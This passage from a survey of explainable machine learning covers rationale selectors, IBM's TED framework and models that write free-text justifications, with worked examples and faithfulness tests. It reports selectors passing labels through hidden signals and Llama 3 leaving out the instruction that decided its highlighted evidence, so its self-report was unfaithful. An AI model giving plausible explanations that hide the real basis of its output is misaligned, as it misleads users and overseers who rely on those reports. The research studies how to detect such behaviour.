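| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Relevant animal only | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

Remove-and-retrain scores the first two selections the same. Without the relevant animal, the colour is useless, so it makes no difference whether the selector showed it. EVAL-X ranks the complete selection highest, but ranks the one that hides the colour above the honest but uninformative one. Only STRIPE-X ranks both honest selections above the one that hides the colour. Puli and colleagues prove that it always does so if the penalty is large enough and the estimates are exact. In practice, the estimates come from other trained models, and errors in them can make an honest selection look dishonest.

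Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, guarantees that features left hidden didn't influence the selection, instead of testing for this. It does this by revealing features in rounds. In each round, the selector's only input is the features it has already revealed, and it either stops or picks more. It can't take any back. In their experiments, SUWR combined high accuracy with few features and was less prone to overfitting.

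The drawback is that the selector has to make its first choice without any information about the input. That suits a medical table, where one might always begin with age or a particular blood test. It seems much less suitable for reviews, because the most revealing word could be anywhere and the selector can't scan the text for it first.

### Third networks and human rationales

Another remedy keeps joint training but adds a third network. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a 2019 design by Yu and colleagues in which this network tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and the selector is trained to make it fail. A selector that kept only a comma would do badly, because the third network could still use "delicious" and "watery" to predict the label. The selector therefore has to include the real evidence in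 the rationale, while the usual penalties keep the rationale short and in connected phrases.

The opponent can't detect every hidden signal, however. In the four-patch images, the colour doesn't help predict the label once the relevant animal is removed, so the opponent would fail, as it should, and the selector could keep hiding the colour. Remove-and-retrain has the same limitation. The selector could also add the comma to a rationale that already contains all the evidence, though the penalty per word discourages this.

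A third network can instead help train the model. *Learn from A Rationalist* uses distillation, where a student model learns from the labels and from the rationales of a teacher, another select-then-predict model. This gives the selector more guidance than a single rating per text, but the student can also inherit the teacher's tendencies. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) uses just one network, which selects and predicts in a single pass.

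Developers can also train the selector on words that people have marked, by adding a penalty whenever its choices differ from theirs. The selector is then very unlikely to choose only a comma. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) notes that collecting these marks is expensive, and it uses Lei and colleagues' model to generate rationales automatically for the tasks with the most data. Human marks mainly improve plausibility, since a selector could match them almost perfectly while signalling the answer through one small deviation, such as whether it includes the final full stop.

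### What came after ERASER

The ERASER benchmark, used in the earlier comparison of attention and LIME on film reviews, gave this line of research common datasets, human-marked rationales and scores. Its sufficiency score can't detect a hidden code, because a code that works is sufficient by definition. Researchers can now use EVAL-X and STRIPE-X to detect such codes.

Newer benchmarks also compare a wider range of explanations. Sun presents two benchmarks for highlighted text. One, from 2025, covers single words, pairs of interacting words, and longer spans. The other, from 2026, examines whether highlights show how a language model used the documents in its prompt. Sun also describes a broader shift from highlights to free-text explanations and written-out reasoning.

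As a result, select-then-predict models have become a specialist topic. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 ways of explaining language models, and none uses a selector to limit what the model may read. Each one either works on a model that has already been trained or asks for an explanation in the prompt.

When a language model is asked to highlight its own evidence, its selections can still contain hidden signals. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The researchers told the model to select every word that its selection depended on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78,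 far below the −0.69 that a selection without hidden signals would get even if it contained no information about the label.

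## How Teaching Explanations for Decisions learns reasons from labelled examples

Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), a framework from IBM Research, lets people write their own reason for every training example, whereas a select-then-predict classifier can explain a decision only by selecting words from the text. TED is a joint model, and its design does not ensure that the reason causes the decision.

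### Training data with a third column

In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) compare the method to training a loan officer. A supervisor shows the new employee some applications and gives the right decision for each, with a reason such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". The employee later gives the same kinds of reasons for new applications.

Ordinary training data pairs the features of each case, X, with the correct decision, Y. TED adds an explanation, E, and the model learns to estimate

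p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

which is the probability of the decision multiplied by the probability of the reason given that decision. An explanation can be a sentence, a picture or even a video, as long as the developers can list all the possible explanations and give each a number.

The reasons don't have to refer to anything in X. A supervisor can write "loan information is not trustworthy" even though no column records trustworthiness. This helps when the features mean little to the people who need the explanation. Because the list of reasons is fixed, an auditor can also read every reason the model could give. But the list must avoid synonyms, because "insufficient salary" and "salary too low" would count as two different reasons.

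Someone has to write the explanations, but Hind and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving a reason along with each label added little work. Adding reasons to old data is much harder, because the people who made the decisions may have left or forgotten why they made them. If the label is an outcome, such as a loan default, perhaps nobody ever knew the reason.

### Eight patients, three treatments and five reasons

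The simplest version of TED merges the decision and the reason into one label. Hind and colleagues illustrate it with eight cancer patients.

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

The method has three steps:

1. Encoding replaces each treatment and its reason with the combined label, so the data has five classes instead of three.
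2. Training fits any ordinary classifier to the patients' features and the combined labels.
3. Decoding splits each predicted label into its two parts. A prediction of B3 becomes "treatment B, for reason 3".

Only the first and last steps are new. A company can therefore keep the learning algorithm it already uses, and keep it secret.

Suppose the trained classifier gives a ninth patient these probabilities:

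| A1 | A2 | B3 | B4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

B3 has the highest probability, so the patient gets treatment B for reason 3. A network with separate outputs for treatments and reasons could compute the same probabilities and give a contradictory answer. Its treatment output would be A, with probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and its reason output would be 3, with probability 0.35, even though reason 3 is a reason for treatment B. The combined classifier can't give this answer because no patient in the training data had the label A3, so it has no A3 class.

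The example also shows a drawback of combined labels. Treatment A was more probable than B overall (0.55 against 0.41), but the model chose B because A's probability was split between two reasons. Developers could avoid this by adding up the probabilities for each treatment, choosing the most probable treatment, and then taking its most probable reason. Here that would give A with reason 1, and the answer would still be consistent.

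This consistency depends on the training data. If a careless officer had approved a loan and given "insufficient salary" as the reason, that pair would become a class, and the model could predict it.

### Learning the reasons for tic-tac-toe moves

Datasets with explanations were rare, so Hind and colleagues made their own. The first covers all 4,520 legal tic-tac-toe positions in which the game is not over. Each position has 19 yes-or-no features: nine for the squares with an X, nine for those with an O, and one for whose turn it is. A program chose the preferred move and the reason by applying four rules in order:

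1. If a move completes three in a row, play it. The reason is "Win".
2. If a move stops the opponent from doing so on the next turn, play it. The reason is "Block".
3. If a move makes two in a row with the third square empty, play it. The reason is "Threat".
4. Otherwise, take the centre, a corner or a side square, in that order of preference. The reason is "Empty".

The team trained a small neural network on 90% of the positions and tested it on the rest. Trained on moves alone, the network had nine classes and predicted the right move 96.5% of the time. With reasons added, it had 36 classes (nine squares times four reasons), and its accuracy on moves rose to 97.4%. Its accuracy on explanations was 96.3%. An appendix to *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, shows that this figure counts an answer as correct only if both the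 move and the reason are right. The network therefore predicted the right move but the wrong reason in only about 1% of test positions.

The gain in move accuracy is small, amounting to only four of about 452 test positions. Still, training on reasons could plausibly improve accuracy. With moves alone, the network has to learn "play the centre" as one class, although the centre can be a winning move in one position and a default in another. The reasons split this class into four simpler ones.

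### Loan decisions altered to fit the reasons

The second dataset contains about 10,000 real applications for home equity loans, released for a competition by FICO, a credit-scoring company. The label records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data came without explanations, so Hind and colleagues trained a program to find rules that predict good borrowers. It found two:

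- at least 23 accounts in good standing, a risk score of at least 70, and revolving debt of at most 63% of the credit limit
- at most 22 accounts in good standing, a risk score of at least 76, and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit

The number of accounts determines which rule applies to a borrower. There are eight explanations, two for good borrowers and six for bad ones. Each explanation for a bad borrower consists of the rule that applies and the reason the borrower failed it, which is the risk score, the debt or both. For example, someone with 30 good accounts, a score of 65 and debt at 50% of the limit fails the first rule because of the score.

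The two rules predicted the real outcomes with 72% accuracy. In the other 28% of cases, the explanation would have contradicted the label, so the team changed the label. A random forest then predicted the altered decisions with 99.2% accuracy when trained without explanations and 99.6% when trained with them. It predicted the explanations with 99.4% accuracy.

These figures are weak evidence of how well TED would do with real loans. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues report in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) that the best models reached only about 74% accuracy on the original outcomes. The 99% comes from recovering two short rules that a program had applied without error. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high, and conclude that a model can learn explanations very accurately to the extent that people's reasons follow simple logic.

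### More reasons, noisier reasons and missing reasons

A human expert would give more varied and less consistent reasons than a program does. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) tested the combined-label version under conditions a little closer to human labelling. They reused the FICO data with new rules and added data on 9,999 employees, some of whom were at risk of leaving. One of the researchers, a manager with 17 years' experience, wrote most of the rules for the employee data. Reasons for leaving included "promotion lag" and "disappointing evaluation". A single reason can cover different patterns in the data, since a long wait for promotion may mean something different in each department.

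The first test increased the number of possible explanations from nine to more than 30. The effect depended heavily on the learning algorithm:

- A random forest stayed close to 100% accurate on both decisions and explanations.
- Logistic regression was less accurate but just as steady. The explanations even raised its accuracy on decisions by up to 3.2 percentage points.
- LightGBM, a popular method that builds many decision trees in sequence, became unstable. Sometimes its decisions were 40 points less accurate than those of a LightGBM model trained without explanations.
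- A support vector machine was also unstable.

For the two unstable methods, average explanation accuracy fell to about 50% in some settings. TED runs with any classifier, but the choice of classifier matters a lot once there are many reasons.

The second test added two kinds of noise to the rules. One imitates officers who disagree about where to draw a line. If t is the threshold between low and medium debt, an applicant with debt x counts as "low" with probability

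g((t − x) / (τσ))

where g is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, σ is the spread of debt among applicants, and τ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the threshold is 40% of the credit limit, σ is 25 and τ is 0.3. An applicant at exactly 40% then has an even chance of counting as low. At 30% the probability is 0.79, and at 10% it is 0.98. The other kind of noise imitates misreading, by moving a category to a neighbouring one with a fixed probability. An officer might read "medium" as "high", for example.

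Hind and colleagues compared the models with an oracle that had access to the original rules. Under both kinds of noise, the random forest and LightGBM performed almost as well as the oracle. Accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, mostly because some of the labels had become impossible to predict.

The last test addressed the effort of writing explanations. The team deleted most of them at random and used the examples that still had one to train models that predict a reason from the features and the decision. Positive and negative decisions had separate models, so a rejected applicant could never receive a reason for approval. The team then replaced the missing explanations with the predicted ones and trained TED as usual.

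With 10% of the explanations left, accuracy dropped only slightly for every method except the support vector machine. On the FICO data, these methods were nearly as accurate with roughly 800 explanations as with 7,900. Even with 1%, or about 80 explanations, the loss was moderate. The team suggests that the concepts were logical and did not need many examples. The methods may therefore need many more examples to learn explanations from human experts, which the study did not test.

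### Separate outputs and stored neighbours

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, tried two other ways to build a TED model. The first is a side-by-side network with two outputs, where λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. The second stores the training examples and compares new inputs with them, like the networks that use weighted votes. Training brings examples with similar decisions or explanations close together. For two images whose descriptions have a cosine similarity of s, the loss is

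1 − s, if they belong together

max(s − m, 0), if they do not

With m = 0.75, a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss if the two images belong together and 0.15 if they don't. A similarity of 0.7 between images that don't belong together adds nothing, because they are far enough apart. For a new image, the model finds the nearest stored images and takes weighted averages of their decisions and explanations.

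The main test used 2,600 photographs of melanomas, harmless moles and another kind of harmless growth. A person without medical expertise had sorted them into 47 groups of similar-looking images, each containing only one diagnosis. Codella and colleagues treated each photograph's group as the explanation for its diagnosis. The table shows some of the better settings for each method.

| Method | Diagnosis | Group |
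|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnoses only | 70.5% | – |
| Trained on groups only | 66.3% | 41.1% |
| Two outputs, λ = 1 | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Two outputs, λ = 25 | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Neighbours, training based on diagnoses | 71.8% | 16.2% |
| Neighbours, training based on groups | 73.3% | 33.7% |

Explanation accuracy never reached 45%, compared with over 96% for explanations that programs had generated from rules. The method with the best diagnoses chose the wrong group about two-thirds of the time. Its diagnoses weren't very good either, since always answering "harmless mole" would have been correct for 67% of the images in the dataset.

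A second experiment predicted how pleasant a molecule smells from nearly 5,000 chemical features that most people could not interpret. The explanation was a set of 19 ratings, such as "sour", "musky" and "burnt", averaged over 49 people. TED should suit this sort of task best. The strongest neighbour model put 65.2% of molecules in the right third for pleasantness, compared with 52.2% for the better of two ordinary methods. But the test set had only 69 molecules, and the same model's accuracy fell to 53.6% when it used two neighbours instead of one. Its average error on the original 100-point scale was also larger than the ordinary methods'.

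The 2018 version gives better evidence that explanations can help with decisions. It used photographs rated for beauty, with ratings of 11 more specific qualities as the explanation. On 1,000 test photographs, a network trained only on beauty chose the correct beauty level out of three 41.4% of the time. Adding the explanations raised this to 47.3% with two outputs and 52.6% with the best neighbour model. The specific ratings probably helped because they contain a lot of information about beauty. A simple model given the true specific ratings chose the correct level 78.9% of the time.

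In the neighbour version, the stored examples determine the decision. The explanation is a second average over the same neighbours, so the list of neighbours describes the model's calculation better than the explanation does.

### From a toolkit to real experts

IBM included the combined-label version in AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit released in 2019. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe the toolkit and sort its methods into types. They call TED "self-explaining", which they distinguish from "directly interpretable" models that most people could understand by looking at them. In the code, however, TED belongs to a class called "directly interpretable", where the term means only that the method doesn't use a second model as a stand-in, so a programmer who saw only the class name could easily expect a model that most people could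 understand by looking at it.

The toolkit also includes a faithfulness metric based on removing features, but the metric doesn't work for a TED explanation such as "promotion lag", which doesn't rank features.

By September 2021, people had downloaded the toolkit more than 26,000 times. In their 2021 paper, Arya and colleagues describe successes in chip manufacturing, customer complaints and consumer lending, but they credit them to other methods in the toolkit.

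Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, tested a related design with real experts. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained a network to score payments on 12 concepts, such as "suspicious items" or "good customer history". Unlike TED, the network then computes its decision from these scores. The team first trained it on millions of payments, which they labelled automatically using about 300 links between the concepts and the company's existing fraud rules. Three fraud analysts then labelled 1,561 payments by hand.

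The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The last two columns give the AUC on 561 of the payments the analysts had labelled, before and after the network trained on the other 1,000.

| Concept | Rule-made labels | Analysts' labels, before | Analysts' labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
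| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The network had learned the rule-made explanations well, but they barely helped it predict the analysts' labels. Training on the analysts' labels improved the average but worsened the results for four concepts, perhaps because the analysts meant different things by them. This is a serious concern for TED because its highest accuracies all come from rule-made explanations.

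In a follow-up from the same company, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) found that the rule-made and human labels overlapped little. But networks trained only on 842 hand-labelled payments caught at most about 15% of fraud when allowed to flag 5% of legitimate payments. Training first on 4.8 million rule-labelled payments raised this above 50%, and then training on the hand-labelled ones improved the explanations.

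Belém and colleagues compute the decision from the concepts because they think that learning decisions and concepts side by side can separate decisions from their explanations. Balayan and colleagues are more cautious about their own network, saying that it doesn't necessarily use the meaning of the concepts even though its decision depends on the concepts' scores.

### A correct reason that is not the cause

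Suppose a lender's officers reject everyone with a low salary, giving the reason "insufficient salary", and approve everyone else with the reason "adequate salary". Most applicants with low salaries live in the north of the city. A TED model receives both the salary and the postcode, but it learns to use only the postcode, perhaps because many of the salary figures in the training data were missing. It gives these answers for 1,000 new applicants:

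| Area | Salary | Applicants | Officers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Low | 475 | Reject, insufficient salary | Reject, insufficient salary |
| North | Adequate | 25 | Approve, adequate salary | Reject, insufficient salary |
| South | Low | 25 | Reject, insufficient salary | Approve, adequate salary |
| South | Adequate | 475 | Approve, adequate salary | Approve, adequate salary |

The model agrees with the officers in 950 cases, so its decisions and explanations are both 95% accurate. The decision and the reason never contradict each other, yet salary has no effect on any of the answers.

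The 25 well-paid northerners could prove their explanation wrong by showing a payslip. The 475 poorly paid northerners would have no reason to doubt theirs, because their salaries are low and an officer would have told them the same thing. But if one of them got a much better job and applied again from the same address, the model would still output "insufficient salary".

Explanation accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gives the same reason as the teacher. It is a useful measure, and few other kinds of explanation have a correct answer to compare with. But it doesn't show what caused the decision. This limitation is easier to overlook because TED can use concepts from outside the data. Even if the lender deleted the salary column, the model could still give "insufficient salary" as a reason with 95% accuracy.

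### When an expert's reasoning is enough

Hind and colleagues write that TED "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user", and they don't claim to show how the model works. They argue that developers need to know about a model's inner workings, but a doctor or a loan applicant is better served by a simple reason in familiar terms. They also cite research finding that people prefer simple and general explanations, even over more likely ones. This is an argument for plausible explanations, but in the postcode example a plausible explanation would make people trust the model for the wrong reason.

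The 2018 paper gives a better justification by defining an explanation as extra information that a person can use to verify the output. If a loan officer reads "insufficient salary", looks up the salary and compares it with the lender's policy, the officer can reach the right decision regardless of how the model produced its output. In the example, an officer who did this for every application, including the approvals, would catch all 50 mistakes. The model's reason then serves as a suggestion about what to check. The officer must be able to verify the reason, and it must be enough to settle the case. "Loan information is not trustworthy" would be much harder to verify than "insufficient salary".

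*SHIELD* (2026) applies a similar idea to patients who may need to see a bone-cancer specialist. One model sorts radiology reports by whether the patient needs a referral, and a separate language model then picks out phrases that support the result. The stated goal is to match how clinicians reason, not to explain how the first model works. A clinician can check the referral against the report.

TED's explanations need a separate test when they have to describe how the model decides, because agreement with an expert doesn't show that they do. A rejected applicant in the United States is entitled to the real reasons and also needs to know what would change the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know whether the model used the postcode.

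### Changing the factor that the model cites

The auditor's test for loan notices, which edits the cited factor, also works for TED, but the tester has to check two outputs, the decision and the reason. For example, if the model rejected a northern applicant with a low salary for "insufficient salary", the tester raises the salary well above the officers' threshold and checks both.

| Decision | Reason | Likely meaning |
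|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both depend on salary in this case |
| Stays | Stays | Neither depends on salary, at least for a change of this size |
| Stays | Changes | Another reason may be enough for rejection, or the decision may ignore salary |
| Changes | Stays | The decision depends on salary, but the reason no longer fits it |

The postcode model would give the second result. The tester could then restore the salary and change the postcode, which would reverse the decision and reveal the real cause. The third result can be correct. If the applicant also has too much debt, the model should still reject the application but give debt as the reason. The fourth can't happen with combined labels if each reason belongs to only one decision, though it can in a network with two separate outputs.

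Combined labels make the test less informative in one respect, because the reason has to change whenever the decision does. Seeing them change together is therefore not evidence of a link between them. The test has to check whether they change in response to the factor given in the reason.

For tic-tac-toe, the existing results already come close to such a test. The dataset contains every legal position, so adding or removing a piece often produces another position in it, and the network was right on about 96% of the positions it hadn't seen. It could hardly have done so well if it ignored the pieces that justify a "Block". Loan data covers only a small part of the possible combinations, and its columns are correlated, so a model like the one that used postcodes could much more easily score well there.

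The test is also hard to apply to some of the reasons that make TED attractive, such as "trustworthy", because the table has no column for trustworthiness that a tester could change. The tester would have to ask the experts for pairs of applications that differ in trustworthiness and as little else as possible, then check whether the model's decision and reason differ between them.

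## Models trained to write a sentence justifying each prediction

A TED model picks its reason from a fixed list. Between 2016 and about 2023, researchers also trained fairly small models to write a new sentence for each input, using sentences written by people as training data. A written sentence can mention details that no list would contain, but this also makes the sentence harder to check against the model's computation.

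### Sentences about birds

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a model to complete sentences such as "This is a western grebe because..." for photographs of 200 bird species. An image classifier first predicts the species, with 84% accuracy. A second network then uses the image features and the predicted species to generate the rest of the sentence one word at a time.

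The training data had five sentences for each photograph, but the people who wrote them were only describing the bird. "This is a white bird with grey wings" is a good description that fits many species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that identify the species:

loss = −log p(human sentence | image, species) − λ · average of p(species | generated sentence)

The first term makes the sentences resemble the human descriptions. For the second, a separate classifier predicts the species from the generated sentence alone. If it gives "bronzed cowbird" a probability of 0.05 after "a black bird" and 0.40 after "a black bird with a red eye", the longer sentence gets eight times the reward. Training uses REINFORCE, the method that Lei and colleagues used to select words.

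The separate classifier predicted the right species from 59% of the full model's sentences, compared with 22% for a model trained only to describe. But a sentence can identify a species without describing the picture accurately. When the team deliberately gave the network the label "painted bunting" for a photograph of a cliff swallow, its output included colours the bird did not have.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the model wrote for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full model averaged 2.78. A version that received only the species name, and so wrote the same sentence for every photograph of a species, averaged 2.92.

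Hendricks and colleagues call their sentences "justifications", meaning that they point out visible evidence that fits the answer. They don't claim to provide "introspection", an account of how the network reached its answer. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a check that searches the image for regions matching phrases from the sentence. This can catch a sentence that misdescribes the bird, but not one that accurately describes a feature the classifier ignored.

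### A sentence and a region of the image

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected sentences that people wrote specifically as explanations. For 18,030 photographs of people doing 397 activities, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...". Other annotators explained the answers to questions about images, such as whether a meal is healthy.

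The model first chooses an answer, using a map that weights each part of the image. It then computes a second map from the image, the question and the answer, which it uses to write a sentence justifying the answer. The user sees the sentence and the second map. The training data contained no marked regions, so the network learned to compute the second map only because doing so improved its sentences.

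Human judges rated the sentences at least as good as a person's explanation for 45.1% of the questions and 38.2% of the activities. Training the model on plain descriptions instead lowered these figures to 34.5% and 22.9%. All four figures come from cases the model had answered correctly.

Park and colleagues also asked people to mark the regions that justified each answer, then measured how well the two maps matched those regions, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement.

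| | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Map used to choose the answer | 0.221 | 0.010 |
| Map shown as the explanation | 0.342 | 0.393 |

This shows, as the team says, that learning to write explanations improves pointing. But for activities, the map that helped choose the answer barely matched the regions that people marked, while the map shown to users matched them fairly well. A user would therefore get too favourable an impression of how the model decided. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision.

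The explanations helped people guess whether the model's answer was right when they could see the correct answer but not the model's. People's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.0% on questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% on activities. Part of the gain may come from explanations that reveal the model's answer. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, people can tell that the model was wrong without understanding the model.

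### What the e-SNLI annotators wrote

Research on text had a much larger dataset, SNLI, which contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid 6,325 people to explain the labels.

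The annotators saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words that mattered most, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. For example, if the premise is that a man leans over a pickup truck and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck, the explanation is that leaning over it implies touching it. They were told to write explanations that make sense on their own. The team judged 9.6% of a sample of 1,000 explanations to be wrong, with the most errors on entailment.

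Models could get SNLI labels right by using shortcuts, which was one reason to want explanations. The word "sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. A network that never saw the premise got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, but a similar network trained to write explanations got only about 7 explanations right. A correct explanation is therefore much harder to produce by shortcut than a correct label.

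### Label first or explanation first

Camburu and colleagues built a label-first model and an explanation-first model. In the label-first model, a network turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses this list to predict the label. The part that writes the explanation receives the same list and starts with the predicted label as its first word. In the explanation-first model, one network writes an explanation without being given a label, and a separately trained network predicts the label from that explanation alone.

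| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The last column comes from the first 100 test examples, which the team graded by hand. For the label-first model, it covers only the 80 examples with a correct label. Counting the other 20 as failures would lower its score to about 28% and widen the gap. The gap comes from model selection as well as the order of label and explanation, because the team chose the label-first model for its label accuracy and the others for their explanations. Adding attention accounts for another 14 points.

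Camburu and colleagues conclude that when the explanation-first model predicts the correct label, it is more likely to have done so for the right reasons. The label depends entirely on the explanation, but the first network has processed the whole input and, as in select-then-predict models, can pass on a label through its choice of words. Annotators often wrote "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailment, so the second network could often predict the label without using X or Y. Given only the human explanations, it was right 96.8% of the time.

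Explanations are less complete on other tasks. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested this on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A model was right 68.6% of the time when given a human explanation and the answer choices, and 80.8% of the time when also given the question. A strict explanation-first design would lose the information that the question adds.

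Writing the reasons first can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a larger language model to write machine-made reasons before its answers. Compared with training on answers alone, this lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems.

### Label and explanation in one string

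*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) replaced separate parts for labels and explanations with a single model based on T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. When the input begins with "explain", the model learns to output a label and an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Otherwise, it outputs only the label. This requires no change to the architecture or the loss, and the training data can mix examples with and without explanations.

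Because the label comes first in the string, WT5 is a predict-then-explain model even though a single network does everything.

The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI. Raters accepted 90 of 100 of its explanations as supporting the predicted label, compared with 78 of 100 written by people. On CoS-E, they accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones. Both rates are low mainly because the dataset is poor, with one annotator giving "health complications" as the explanation for why a printer needs ink.

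WT5 learned to write explanations from only 100 human explanations and still beat the best earlier model's similarity score on e-SNLI. It probably needed so few because T5 had already learned from web text how people give reasons. Those 100 explanations seem unlikely to have taught it to report its own computation.

### What similarity to human explanations measures

Researchers often scored written explanations with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with human versions. BLEU is a weak measure even of plausibility. On e-SNLI, the label-first model scored 22.4 and a third annotator scored 22.5 against the first two, yet only about a third of the model's explanations were correct.

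Human ratings measure plausibility better than similarity scores do, but even a perfect result on either measure could not establish faithfulness. The e-SNLI annotators had never seen any of the models, so their sentences would be the same whether a network compared the premise with the hypothesis or just checked for the word "sleeping". Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier evaluations, and Narang and colleagues warn that WT5 could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

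### Searching for contradictions

One way to test explanations without a human reference is to compare them with each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for contradictory explanations from the explanation-first model with attention:

1. Train a reverse network that receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. Take one of the model's explanations and turn it into statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by rewording it to fit another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
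3. Use the reverse network to write a hypothesis for each of these statements.
4. Run the original model on the same premise with the new hypothesis, and check whether it produces exactly the contradictory statement.

In one case, the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment because "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis that he was outside, it predicted contradiction because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

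Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the test set. A search that also accepted paraphrases would probably find more. The researchers found no contradictions when they looked by hand.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that an explanation is unfaithful. A model might detect a dog in a picture when asked about animals and miss it when asked about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be faithful explanations. The snowboarding model computed its label from the explanation alone, so the false sentence did lead to the wrong label.

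*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) improved the search for contradictions by using databases of general knowledge. Models with better explanations did not always produce fewer contradictions. Giving the models relevant background knowledge reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them.

### Whether the label and explanation are linked

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a joint T5 model's label and explanation depend on the same things. They first added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the noise ruins one output but leaves the other intact, the two can't be closely linked.

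One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at noise levels up to 15. At 20, both the answer and the explanation were nonsense. The same pattern held across the datasets.

The second test uses gradients to find the words that matter most to the label, hides them, and retrains the model. Hiding these words damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation also lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words did.

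Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this link as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is necessary because, if the label and the explanation depended on unrelated parts of the input, the explanation could match the real reason for the label only by chance.

Passing both tests does not show that an explanation gives the real reason for a prediction. For example, a network might predict "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". Given the premise that a woman is bowling, it might explain that nobody can bowl and sleep at the same time. Enough noise would ruin both the prediction and the explanation, and hiding "sleeping" would damage both. The network could therefore pass both tests even though the bowling played no part in its prediction. A tester could expose this by changing the premise to a woman lying in bed with her eyes closed, because the network would still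 predict "contradiction".

### Inserting words and rebuilding the input

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two tests that edit the input. The first inserts a word or short phrase that changes the prediction, then checks whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the model predicted "neutral" for the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

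The team searched for such insertions using random adjectives and adverbs, and using a network trained to suggest words that would change the label. With each method, they tried four candidates in each of four places.

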